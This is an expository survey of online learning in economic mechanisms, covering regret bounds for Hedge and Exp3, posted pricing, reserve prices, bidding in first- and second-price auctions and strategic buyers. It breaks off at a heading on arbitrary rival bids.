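# Online learning in economic mechanisms: auctions, contracts, market making, brokerage and Bayesian persuasion

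## Regret, feedback and the basic learning algorithms

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions, in which a learner makes a choice, sees something of the result, and chooses again. An economic mechanism is a set of rules under which people with private information bid, trade, work or inform one another. Online learning applies to a mechanism when one party deals with many people in turn and does not know them. A seller posts a price without knowing what the next customer would pay. An advertiser bids for thousands of slots against rivals whose bids it may never see. The same difficulty arises for an employer who pays by results, a broker who names one price to a buyer and a seller, and a market maker (a dealer who stands ready both to buy and to sell). It also arises for a sender who decides how much of its information to pass on, a problem economists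 call Bayesian persuasion.

Classical economic theory usually assumes that a decision maker knows the probability distribution over the people it will meet, and looks for the best rule given that distribution. Online learning drops this assumption and studies how much worse the decision maker does without that knowledge.

The formal setting is a game of T rounds, and T is called the horizon. In round t the learner picks an action aₜ from a set of K actions, say K possible prices. Every action a has some payoff uₜ(a) between 0 and 1 in that round, and the learner collects uₜ(aₜ). Regret compares the learner's total with that of the best single action in hindsight:

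Regret = max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero, and the learner has "sublinear regret" or "no regret". In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review for economists, Hartline (2026) defines regret as an average per round and calls the same condition "vanishing regret".

The best fixed action is a modest benchmark. A clairvoyant seller would change the price for every customer, but Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that no learner can keep its regret sublinear against every possible sequence of actions. An intermediate benchmark is the best rule in a class of N rules, such as "bid 70% of what the item is worth to you", and the regret bound depends on N only through its logarithm. Swap regret strengthens the benchmark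 differently, by measuring how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. A seller with low regret may still earn little profit if every fixed price does badly.

### Hedge: when every payoff is visible

With full feedback, the learner can work out after each round what every action would have earned. Playing the action with the highest total so far works well when the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, but an opponent who knows the method can make it fail. Hartline proves that an opponent can do this to any deterministic rule, so the learner has to randomize. In each round, the opponent assigns payoff 0 to the action the rule is about to choose and 1 to all the others. The learner earns nothing over T rounds, while some fixed action earns at least T/2.

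Hedge, or exponential weights, chooses actions at random, favoring those that have done well so far. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him, dividing his money among them in each race according to how well they are doing. He hopes to end the season nearly as rich as if he had given all the money to the luckiest friend. The algorithm starts every action with weight 1 and, in each round, chooses an action with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Once all the payoffs are revealed, it multiplies each action's weight by (1+ε) raised to the power of that action's payoff, where ε is a small number called the learning rate.

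Hartline works a four-round example with two actions and ε = 1, so that a payoff of 1 doubles a weight:

| Round | Weights of A and B | Probabilities | Payoffs | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |

The learner expects to earn 1.7 in all. Either action on its own would have earned 2, so regret is 0.3.

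The table also contains the idea of the proof. The total weight goes from 2 to 3, 5, 6 and finally 8, and in each round the growth factor is exactly one plus the learner's expected gain. For general payoffs and a general ε the factor is at most one plus ε times the gain. A learner that earns little therefore has a total weight that hardly grows. But the total can never be smaller than the weight of the best action, which is (1+ε) to the power of that action's earnings. Write OPT for the earnings of the best action and ALG for the learner's expected earnings. Then

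(1+ε)^OPT ≤ K · e^(ε·ALG),

and taking logarithms gives ALG ≥ (1−ε)·OPT − (ln K)/ε. A large ε loses money by overreacting to noise, and a small one loses it by learning slowly. Setting ε = √((ln K)/T) balances the two losses and bounds regret by 2√(T ln K).

With 100 prices and a million rounds, this regret bound is about 4,300, less than half a per cent of the maximum possible earnings. No algorithm can improve on the order √(T log K). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows why with an example in which each of K actions pays 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. No learner can expect to earn more than T/2, but the luckiest action earns about √(T log K) more than that. Tuning ε requires knowing the horizon T, but a learner that does not know it can restart the algorithm in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, which increases the regret bound by only a constant factor.

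### Exp3: when only one payoff is visible

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose, so it must sometimes choose an action just to find out about it. For example, a shopkeeper whose customer walks away from a price of 5 does not find out whether 4 would have worked. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), since a gambler facing K machines learns only about the one he plays.

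Auer and colleagues solve the problem by giving Hedge estimates of the missing payoffs. Their algorithm, Exp3, picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability γ and otherwise follows the Hedge probabilities. If it chose an action that had probability p and received payoff x, it estimates that action's payoff as x/p and every other action's payoff as zero. Hedge then updates its weights as if these estimates were the real payoffs. For example, an action with probability 0.1 and payoff 0.6 gets an estimate of 6 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, which averages to 0.6. The estimates are far off in any single round, but Hedge only needs them to be correct on average.

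How much regret the noise adds to the bound depends on the analysis. Hartline bounds the credits by their largest possible value, which gives an easy proof and a guarantee of order T^(2/3). Auer and colleagues use the fact that huge credits are rare to get a bound of 2.63√(KT ln K). They also prove that, when K is at most T, every algorithm has regret of at least (1/20)√(KT) on some instance. Up to constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(ln K), which later algorithms removed. One of these, Tsallis-INF, replaces the exponential weights with a different rule, and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives its guarantee as 32√((K−1)T) for payoffs in [0,1]. The minimax rate under bandit feedback, meaning the growth of regret that the best algorithm can guarantee on the worst instance, is therefore √(KT).

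The Exp3 bound grows faster with the number of actions K than the full-feedback bound does. With 100 prices and a million rounds, Exp3 guarantees an expected regret of at most about 56,000, thirteen times the bound for Hedge. In a single run, however, Exp3's reward estimates vary so much that regret might reach the order of T^(3/4). Auer and colleagues fix this by adding a margin for uncertainty to each estimate.

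### Other kinds of feedback, and where the rounds come from

Few mechanisms give exactly full or bandit feedback. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A losing bidder who learns the winning bid knows that any bid below it would also have lost, which is more than bandit feedback. But the bidder still does not know what the item would have been worth to it, so it has less than full feedback. A broker can have less than bandit feedback. If it names a price and sees only whether both sides accepted, it does not know how much they gained from the trade, so it cannot compute the payoff of its own choice. Slivkins describes the general framework, partial monitoring, in which each action produces a payoff and a separate message, and the learner sees only the message.

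Payoffs can come from a stochastic or an adversarial environment. In a stochastic environment, each round is an independent draw from one fixed, unknown distribution. In an adversarial environment, an opponent fixes an arbitrary sequence of rounds in advance. For a finite list of actions under bandit feedback, the worst-case regret rate is the same in both, because Auer and colleagues prove their lower bound with independent draws. Older results for stochastic bandits give much lower regret, of order ln T, because they hold one distribution fixed as T goes to infinity, whereas the lower bound uses distributions that get harder as T grows.

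When payoffs are random, the learner can be compared with either the action that turned out best or the action with the highest expected payoff. In the example of the K fair coins, regret against the action that turned out best is of order √(T log K), but regret against the action with the highest expected payoff is zero, because all the coins have the same expected payoff. Results on auctions and trade mostly use the benchmark based on expected payoffs.

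The problem is harder when the opponent reacts to the learner's actions. Slivkins remarks that bidders who notice a seller adjusting its minimum price may change how they bid. Regret is still well defined, but it compares the learner with a fixed action on a history that the fixed action would not have produced.

### Prices on a grid

A price can be any number between 0 and 1, so the number of actions K is infinite, and so are the bounds √(KT) and √(T log K). The standard remedy is to try only K evenly spaced prices. Suppose that moving the price by w changes the expected payoff by at most w (a Lipschitz condition with constant 1). Some grid point is then within about 1/K of the best price, so using only the grid loses at most about T/K over T rounds. Learning which grid point is best loses about another √(KT). A finer grid reduces the first loss and increases the second. The two are equal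 when K = T^(1/3), where each is T^(2/3). With a million rounds, this means trying 100 prices and losing about 10,000 to the gaps in the grid and another 10,000 to learning.

If the learner chooses d numbers at once, a grid of spacing s has about (1/s)^d points. Restricting choices to the grid then adds regret of order sT, and learning which grid point is best adds √(T/s^d). The two terms balance at s = T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). For two numbers, such as a buying price and a selling price, that is T^(3/4). *Bandits and experts in metric spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) extends the analysis to any set of choices with a notion of distance. Under full feedback, regret depends on the number of grid points K only through its logarithm, so the learner can use a very fine grid and keep regret near √T in any fixed number of dimensions.

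These exponents look close together, but they describe very different learners. Constants and logarithms aside:

| Rate | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Average loss per round | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| T^(3/4) | about 31,600 | about 0.03 | 100,000,000 |

### A bump among K places

No method can beat the grid in the worst case. The argument, which recurs throughout the subject, starts with K actions that each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability 1/2 + ε. Telling the better action from an ordinary one takes about 1/ε² tries, so checking all K actions takes about K/ε² rounds. If the horizon T is shorter than that, the learner probably misses the better action and loses about ε in most rounds. The worst ε for the learner is about √(K/T), which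 makes the total loss about √(KT).

For prices, Slivkins replaces the single good action with a bump in expected payoff, which is 1/2 everywhere except near one hidden price, where it rises to 1/2 + ε. Since payoffs change gradually with price, a bump of height ε must also be about ε wide, so it has about 1/ε possible locations. With a million rounds and a bump 0.01 high, there are 50 locations and each takes about 10,000 rounds to test, so a full search uses half the horizon at a loss of 0.01 a round. Setting the number of locations near T^(1/3) gives a lower bound of order T^(2/3), which matches the upper bound from the grid.

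Applying this template to a real mechanism requires constructing a population whose behaviour produces the bump. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2023) do this for a bidder in *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations*. Every bid between 1/4 and 3/4 has the same expected payoff, except in one small bump. Bids outside the bump produce the same distribution of feedback whether or not it exists, so the bidder can find it only by bidding there. The constants in such proofs are tiny. This theorem guarantees a regret of at least (3/10,000)·T^(2/3), which is only 3 after a million rounds, so the result is useful for how fast regret grows rather than for its size.

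### Payoffs that jump

The grid argument needs payoffs that change gradually, but in economic mechanisms they often jump, because the effect of the learner's choice usually depends on whether someone else says yes or no. A bidder with valuation v who bids b against a highest rival bid m earns v − b if b ≥ m and nothing otherwise. When b reaches m, the payoff jumps from 0 to v − m, which is negative if the item is worth less than m. Similarly, raising a price by a cent can lose the customer, and slightly reducing a bonus can make a worker stop trying. Over many rounds, upward and downward jumps occur at different points, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the region of nearly optimal bids can be arbitrarily small, so a grid can miss it.

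The usual fix is to assume smoothness. A distribution is σ-smooth if the probability of any set of outcomes is at most 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. For example, if the highest rival bid has a σ-smooth distribution with σ = 0.1, it falls in a given interval of width 0.01 with probability at most 0.1. Raising one's bid by w then changes the expected payoff by at most w + w/σ, where w accounts for the higher payment and w/σ for the chance that the raise changes who wins. The expected payoff therefore no longer jumps, even though the payoff in a single round still can, and the grid argument applies again. A smooth adversary may change the distribution in every round as long as each one is smooth.

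Smoothness is a convenient assumption, but actual bids and prices cluster at round numbers, which smoothness forbids. If the rules allow only whole cents, K is finite and the problem disappears. Slivkins reports another solution, which is to weaken the benchmark by comparing the learner with a random price from a short interval instead of a single exact price.

Without any such help, regret can be linear, and the proof uses a "needle in a haystack" construction. In the version of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, c is a secret number between 1/3 and 1/2. In each round, with equal probability, either the item is worth 1 and the highest rival bid is c, or the item is worthless and the highest rival bid is slightly above c. Bidding exactly c wins every item worth 1 and no worthless ones, which earns at least 1/4 a round on average. A lower bid wins nothing. A bid high enough to win in both cases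 pays more than 1/3 each round for an item worth 1/2 on average, so it earns at most 1/6.

Suppose the bidder sees only the values of the items it wins. Each round then has three possible outcomes (a loss, a win worth 0, or a win worth 1), so any fixed strategy can produce at most about 3^T different bids over all possible histories. Nature makes the gap far narrower than 3^(−T), so almost certainly none of those bids lands in it. The bidder sees whether it won and can use this to close in on c by trial and error, but the gap is too narrow to reach in T rounds, and its regret is at least T/13.

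If the rounds were independent, a bidder who saw the rival bids would escape this trap, because she would soon see c. Smoothness also rules out the trap, since rival bids could not be concentrated on two points. However, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret is linear even under full feedback when the rounds are adversarial and not smooth.

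## Setting prices and reserves, and bidding in second-price auctions

The simplest mechanism to learn is a posted price. In each round a new customer arrives with a valuation v between 0 and 1, the seller names a price p, and the customer buys if v is at least p. The seller earns p from a sale and nothing otherwise, and sees only a yes or a no. (A seller who also has an unknown cost to cover is in the position of a market maker.)

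Suppose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1. A price p then sells with probability 1−p, so it earns p(1−p) on average. Average revenue is highest at p = 1/2, where the seller earns 1/4 per round, so the benchmark, the best single price, earns T/4 over T rounds. A price that differs from 1/2 by d earns d² less per round, so prices of 0.4 and 0.6 both earn 0.24.

### Three rates for posted prices

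In *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), Kleinberg and Leighton worked out how much revenue a seller loses by not knowing the revenue curve. The IEEE Computer Society, in its *Test of Time 2003 Award*, credits it as the first paper to study regret in mechanism design. The paper covers customers who all have the same valuation, customers whose valuations are drawn independently from one distribution, and an adversarial sequence of customers.

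When all customers share one valuation, regret is of order log log T. Kleinberg and Leighton search cautiously, because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while a price slightly too low loses only the difference. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) describes their method. A seller who has narrowed the valuation to an interval of width 1/2 raises the price from the bottom in steps of 1/4 until a customer refuses. The refusal leaves an interval of width 1/4, which the seller climbs in steps of 1/16, and the next interval has width 1/16 and steps of 1/256. The more obvious method, halving the interval with each price, takes about 20 prices for a million customers, and each of them may lose a sale.

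Each step is the square of the interval's width w. A climb therefore contains at most 1/w sales, each priced at most w below the valuation, so the seller loses at most 1 in total on the sales and at most 1 more on the refusal. With a million customers, five climbs are enough to narrow the interval below a millionth, and the seller then charges every remaining customer its lower end. Every algorithm loses at least a constant times log log T for some valuation, a lower bound that *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) also attributes to Kleinberg and Leighton.

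When valuations are random, the seller has to repeat a price many times to find out how often it sells. If the revenue curve has a smooth peak, regret is still only of order √T, up to logarithms. With uniform valuations and a grid of K prices, the best grid price is within 1/(2K) of the peak, so it loses at most 1/(4K²) per round, far less than the 1/K that the general grid argument allows. A price at distance d from the peak loses d² per round and takes about 1/d⁴ rounds to rule out, for a total loss of about 1/d². These losses sum to about K² over the grid. With K = T^(1/4), or 32 prices for a million rounds, the total loss from restricting prices to the grid and the total loss from ruling out bad prices are both of order √T.

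The seller cannot do better than √T, because sales at the best price may not reveal that it is the best. If valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5 and half the customers accept it. If they are uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, half the customers still accept 0.5, but the best price is 0.45. A seller who always charges 0.5 therefore never learns which population it faces. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (2020) calls a price "uninformative" if all the possible demand curves cross there. The seller must try other prices to learn more, which costs revenue if 0.5 was right. When the two best prices are δ apart, the experiments cost about 1/δ² and ignoring the difference costs about δ²T. Both are √T when δ = T^(−1/4).

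In the worst case, regret is of order T^(2/3). If the share of customers willing to pay p is proportional to 1/p, every price over a wide range earns the same revenue, and shifting a few valuations can create a small peak in revenue almost anywhere in that range. The seller then has to search about T^(1/3) places for the peak.

Accounts of the theorem differ on when this rate applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives √T for random valuations and T^(2/3) for adversarial ones, whereas *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* reports the T^(2/3) lower bound for random draws from an unknown distribution. These accounts are compatible because the √T rate requires the revenue curve to have a well-behaved peak. Without one, random valuations can be as hard to price for as adversarial ones. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (2011) therefore states the √T rate with a constant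 that depends on the distribution.

### Why a slightly lower price is safe

The seller needs no smoothness assumption, even though revenue drops to zero when a slightly higher price loses the customer, because revenue can only jump downward as the price rises. Anyone who would buy at p would also buy at p−w, so lowering the price by w never reduces revenue by more than w. Payoffs with this property are called one-sided Lipschitz.

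Rounding the best price down to the nearest of K grid prices therefore loses at most 1/K per round, for any sequence of valuations. Exp3 on a grid of T^(1/3) prices then guarantees regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even when an adversary chooses the valuations. The revenue curve cannot have a narrow peak that the grid misses, because revenue falls only gradually as the price drops below a peak.

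The condition can fail when several buyers arrive in turn for one item, because a lower price for the first buyer may sell the item before a buyer with a higher valuation arrives. Singla and Wang (2023) study this sequential problem and prove that regret is linear for adversarial valuations. Their positive results include regular distributions, for which v − (1−F(v))/f(v) increases with v, where F(v) is the probability of a valuation below v and f is the density. The uniform and exponential distributions are regular. For a single buyer with a regular distribution, the revenue curve has one peak, and their algorithm approaches it with a kind of binary search, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

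Many populations are not regular because they contain only a few types of customer, such as students, tourists and companies. The best price is then one of n valuations, which the seller does not know. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) proved that worst-case regret is at least of order √(nT) even if the seller knows the valuations. Its upper bound had an extra term that grew without limit as the valuations got closer together, and the paper left open whether this term was avoidable.

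Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards*, show that it is. Their algorithm first looks only for large drops in demand, discards prices that are clearly too poor, and then halves the size of drop it looks for, so it spends no rounds locating drops too small to matter. Its regret is of order √(nT), up to logarithms, which is optimal for n up to T^(1/3). With a million rounds and ten types of customer, this is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 for the general rate. The two are equal at 100 types. The same algorithm learns linear contracts, which pay a worker a fixed share of the proceeds.

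### Learning a reserve price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding their valuation is optimal whatever the others do. For a bidder with valuation 0.6, raising the bid to 0.7 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 0.6 and 0.7, and the bidder then wins at a loss. Lowering the bid to 0.5 can only make the bidder lose auctions they would have won at a profit.

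The seller can add a reserve price r, below which it will not sell. If the two highest bids are 0.7 and 0.5, a reserve of 0.4 earns 0.5, a reserve of 0.6 earns 0.6, and a reserve of 0.8 earns nothing. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) shows that, for two bidders with uniform valuations, a reserve of 1/2 raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, but leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time and halves each bidder's expected profit. For regular distributions, the best reserve is the price v at which v − (1−F(v))/f(v) equals zero. This price does not depend on the number of bidders. With one bidder, the reserve is a posted price.

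A seller who does not know F can learn from the payments alone. *Regret minimization for reserve prices in second-price auctions* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour, 2015) assumes that all bids are independent draws from the same arbitrary distribution and that the seller knows the number of bidders or its distribution. Any payment above the reserve must equal the second-highest bid. Suppose there are two bidders, the reserve is zero, and the payment exceeds 0.5 in a quarter of the auctions. Both bids exceed 0.5 in those auctions, so by independence each bid exceeds 0.5 half the time, and at least one does so three quarters of the time. The seller therefore knows, without having tried a reserve of 0.5, that it would sell in three quarters of auctions. The same calculation at other prices gives the revenue curve above the current reserve.

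No comparable method works below the reserve, so the seller has to start low. The algorithm begins with a reserve of zero, estimates the curve, discards reserves that are clearly worse than the best, moves up to the lowest remaining reserve and repeats. Its stages last about T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) rounds and so on, or 1,000, 32,000 and 178,000 rounds when T is a million. Estimates from a stage of length L are off by about 1/√L, and with these lengths each stage adds about √T to the regret. Since there are only about log log T stages, total regret is of order √T up to logarithms. In *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* (2019), a seller who sees the two highest bids in every past auction also has regret of order √T, so observing only revenue increases regret very little here.

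If the bids form an arbitrary sequence, this inference from payments no longer works, but a seller who sees the highest bid along with the revenue can compute what every higher reserve would have earned in that round. *Reserve price optimization in second-price auctions* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) adapts Exp3 to use this feedback and occasionally sets a reserve of zero, which reveals the revenue at every reserve. This replaces the number of grid prices K in the Exp3 regret bound with roughly log K, so the grid can have √T prices and regret is of order √T·log T. Plain Exp3 on a grid guarantees only regret of order T^(2/3).

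Sellers need the freedom to lower the reserve. Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, study a seller who has only old records, in which bidders below the past reserve left no bid. They give two distributions that produce identical records at a reserve of 1, so no amount of such data can tell them apart, although the best reserve is 2/3 for one and 1/2 for the other. The researchers also derive the reserve with the smallest worst-case loss. In these ambiguous cases, it is always below the old reserve if the distribution satisfies a standard shape condition. In their tests on eBay bids, reusing the old opening bid lost up to 54% of the best possible revenue.

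### Bidding for an item of unknown value

The advice to bid one's valuation is of little use to an advertiser who must buy some slots to learn what they are worth. Weed, Perchet and Rigollet (2015), in *Online learning in repeated auctions*, study a bidder who observes an item's value only after winning it. If the values are independent draws with mean v, the best fixed bid is v. A bidder who bids the average value it has observed so far may stop winning if its first few items are worthless, and it then gets no more observations to correct its estimate.

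Their algorithm, UCBID, therefore overbids on purpose. It bids 1 in the first auction, and in round t, after ω wins, it bids

average value so far + √(3·ln t / (2ω)),

capped at 1. After 100 wins in 1,000 auctions with an average value of 0.5, it bids about 0.82. The margin is large enough that the bid rarely falls below v, so the bidder hardly ever misses an item worth having. Overbidding costs money only when the best rival bid lies between v and the bid, and each such win supplies another observation that shrinks the margin. The total cost is at most about 2√(6T ln T), or 18,000 over a million rounds. The rival bids may follow any pattern, provided that each is independent of the item's value.

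Regret is often much lower. If no rival ever bids between v and v+Δ, overbidding by less than Δ is harmless, and regret is at most about 12·(ln T)/Δ. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 1,700. If rival bids are independent draws from a distribution with bounded density, few of them land just above v, and regret is of order (log T)². The algorithm works without being told in advance which case applies, and Weed and colleagues prove that its rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

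When the values are adversarial too, a fixed grid of bids can miss the best one. Weed and colleagues' second algorithm, ExpTree, builds its grid from the rival bids, which it sees after every auction. All bids between two neighbouring rival bids would have won the same auctions at the same prices, so ExpTree treats them as one action. Its regret is at most 4√(T·ln(1/Δ)), where Δ is now the width of the interval that contains the best bid. If this interval is 0.01 wide, the regret over a million rounds is at most about 8,600. If it is exponentially narrow, the bound is too large to be useful, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this.

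An advertiser gains less from a second advertisement shown a minute after the first, but all of the above assumes that winning one item does not change the value of later ones. *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values and Aggregated Feedback* (Heymann and Sakhi, 2026) lets the value depend on the time since the last win, and the bidder sees only aggregate results at the end of each horizon. The bidder must weigh the value of the current item against the effect of winning it on later values. Regret is still close to logarithmic when the model's components are piecewise linear, and grows with a cube root when they are only smooth.

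### Buyers who come back

A buyer who returns every day has a reason to refuse a good price if refusing leads the seller to lower the price tomorrow, while a buyer who appears only once does not. This matters on advertising exchanges, where the same advertiser may want thousands of slots a day and often faces no rival bidder, so only the reserve keeps the price up.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes how the usual regret guarantee fails against a strategic buyer. Suppose the buyer values each slot at 0.8 but accepts only prices below 0.05. A no-regret seller learns that higher prices earn nothing and ends up charging less than 0.05, and a better learning algorithm reaches that price sooner. The seller's regret is low because no fixed price would have earned more from this sequence of refusals, yet it has lost nearly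 all its revenue.

They therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from a truthful buyer. The seller announces its algorithm, and the buyer responds to maximize its total discounted profit, in which profit in round t counts γ^(t−1) times as much as profit in round 1. The sum of these weights, T_γ, measures the buyer's patience. It is at most 10 for γ = 0.9 and equals T for a buyer who does not discount.

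Every seller algorithm has strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 for some buyer, so regret against a perfectly patient buyer is linear in the number of rounds. The proof reduces the repeated interaction to a single sale. A buyer with valuation v can act as if its valuation were b, and would do so if that led to better prices and purchases. Averaging the prices and purchases over the rounds, using the discount weights, gives a one-shot mechanism in which the buyer reports its valuation and has no reason to lie. No such mechanism can come close to extracting the full valuation from every possible buyer, so the seller cannot do so over repeated rounds either.

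A buyer's impatience helps the seller, because a buyer who refuses a price below its valuation loses a profitable purchase now in return for lower prices later. For a buyer with a fixed valuation, Amin and colleagues start the price at 1 and multiply it by √T/(1+√T) after each refusal. With a million rounds, each refusal lowers future prices by only 0.1%, so soon after the price falls below the valuation, the buyer gains more by accepting. Once the buyer has accepted a price, it never refuses again. Regret is of order T_γ·√T. For a valuation of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it is at most about 21,000 over the million rounds, in which a truthful buyer would have paid 500,000.

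Later algorithms punish refusals more directly by repeating a rejected price for several rounds before lowering it. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* obtains regret of order T_γ·log T·log log T this way. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), subsequent work reduced the regret to order log log T for a fixed discount rate, which is the same growth rate as with a truthful buyer.

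If the buyer's valuation changes at random from round to round, the seller can infer less from one refusal. Amin and colleagues' algorithm therefore tests every price on a finite list for a long stretch before settling on the best, and repeats this in phases of doubling length. The long tests improve accuracy and also discourage manipulation, because a buyer who wants to distort them must give up many good purchases. Between tests, the buyer has no reason to lie because its decisions do not affect later prices. If the probability of a purchase changes gradually with the price and the buyer's patience T_γ grows like T^c with c below 1, regret is at most of order T^(√c), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound is T^c, so for T_γ = T^(1/4) the upper bound is √T while the lower bound is T^(1/4).

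## Bidding in first-price auctions

The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so a bidder who bids exactly what the item is worth to it never makes a profit. To profit, it must bid less, which advertisers call bid shading. The best amount to shade depends on the rivals' bids. If the item is worth 0.8 to the bidder and the highest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 1, a bid of b between 0 and 1 wins with probability b and then earns 0.8−b, for an expected payoff of (0.8−b)b. The best bid is 0.4, which wins two auctions in five and earns 0.16 per round on average. Bids of 0.3 and 0.5 both earn 0.15 on average.

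A bidder with value v earns (v−b)F(b) on average by bidding b, where F(b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is at most b. Achddou, Cappé and Garivier (2021), in *Fast Rate Learning in Stochastic First Price Bidding*, picture this payoff as the area of a rectangle of width v−b and height F(b), and point out that two different rectangles can tie for the largest area. The best bid never falls as the value rises, but it can jump at such a tie. For example, suppose the value is 0.8 and the rival bids 0.2 or 0.5 with equal probability. Bidding 0.2 wins half the auctions at a profit of 0.6, and bidding 0.5 wins all of them at a profit of 0.3, so both earn 0.3 on average. The best bid therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 as the value rises past 0.8.

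Online advertising has made bidding in first-price auctions a practical problem. AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX, which run auctions for advertising slots, began to switch from second-price to first-price auctions in 2017. Google Ad Manager completed its switch in 2019, and Google AdSense followed in 2021. One reason for the change was trust. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an exchange running second-price auctions can raise the price by inflating the second-highest bid without the winner noticing.

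Another reason was that publishers had begun offering the same slot on several exchanges at once. *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (Han, Zhou and Weissman, 2020) gives an example in which the bids are 5 and 3 on one exchange and 10 and 1 on another. Under second-price rules, the exchanges sell at 3 and 1, so the publisher chooses the first exchange and the advertiser who bid 10 loses to the one who bid 5. Under first-price rules, the publisher compares 5 with 10, and the advertiser who bid 10 wins.

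### When the bidder knows the value

Many advertisers have a model that estimates what a slot is worth before each auction. Since the value changes from round to round, the natural benchmark is a policy that maps each value to a bid, rather than a single fixed bid.

Suppose first that the bidder finds out only whether it won. A simple approach sorts the values into C groups and learns the best of K bids separately for each group. Learning over the CK combinations contributes √(CKT) to the regret, and rounding adds about T/C + T/K. The best choice is C = K = T^(1/4), which gives total regret of order T^(3/4).

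*Contextual Bandits with Cross-Learning* (Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2019) improves on this by using the result of each bid to learn about every value. If a bid of 0.4 wins an item worth 0.8, it earns 0.4. The same bid would also have won if the item had been worth 0.6, and would have earned 0.2. The regret from learning therefore no longer depends on the number of groups, and the total regret is √(KT) + T/K, or T^(2/3) with the best grid.

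According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the minimax rate is T^(2/3) when rival bids are drawn independently from one distribution, even if the values are adversarial. If both are adversarial, the rate is T^(3/4), because the adversary can link rival bids to values, so what the bidder learns at one value helps little at another. Hu and colleagues report that T^(2/3) is again possible against adversarial rival bids if the values are drawn at random from one distribution, even if the bidder doesn't know that distribution.

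A bidder who sees only wins and losses cannot guarantee regret below order T^(2/3), even if every item has the same value. If the value is 1, a bid of b earns 1−b whenever the highest rival bid m is at most b. This is the same problem as charging a price of 1−b to a customer whose valuation is 1−m, so Han and colleagues can take the lower bound from Kleinberg and Leighton's work on posted prices.

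If the auctioneer announces the winning bid, regret falls to √T. A bidder who bids 0.3 and loses to a bid of 0.5 knows that any bid below 0.5 would also have lost and any bid above it would have won. A bidder who wins with 0.3 knows that any higher bid would also have won, but not whether 0.2 would have been enough. Either way, the bidder can calculate what every higher bid would have earned, whatever the item is worth to them, so low bids are the most informative, although they rarely win.

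The bidder could bid 0 for the first T^(2/3) rounds and record the winning bids. With a million rounds, the bidder can estimate F to within about 0.01 from these 10,000 observations, so the opening rounds and the later errors each add about 10,000 to the regret. The total is still of order T^(2/3). To reach √T, the bidder has to learn while bidding sensibly.

Han and colleagues do this by keeping a list of candidate bids for each value. The algorithm always bids the lowest candidate for the current value, which gives information about all the others. It then deletes candidates that clearly earn less than the best. It also uses the fact that the best bid never falls as the value rises, so if 0.2 is too low for an item worth 0.6, it is also too low for one worth 0.8. Applying this rule keeps the lowest candidate for a small value at or below the lowest candidate for a larger one, so every round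 with a small value also provides data for all larger values.

The bidder has the least data for small values. If the values are random draws, only about a tenth of the rounds provide data for a value at the tenth percentile, which makes its errors about three times as large as they would be with data from every round. But few values are that low, and averaged over all values, the shortage only doubles the error. Regret is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

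An adversary could present all the large values first, so that the bidder knows nothing about low bids when the small values arrive. Han and colleagues handle this case by estimating F in pieces. The probability that a bid of 0.3 wins equals the probability that 0.5 wins, minus the probability that the rival bid falls between them. Every bid up to 0.5 helps to estimate the first probability. The second is small, so estimating it accurately takes fewer low bids. Regret is again of order √T up to logarithms for any sequence of values, but the rival bids must still be independent draws from one distribution.

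### Arbitrary rival bids

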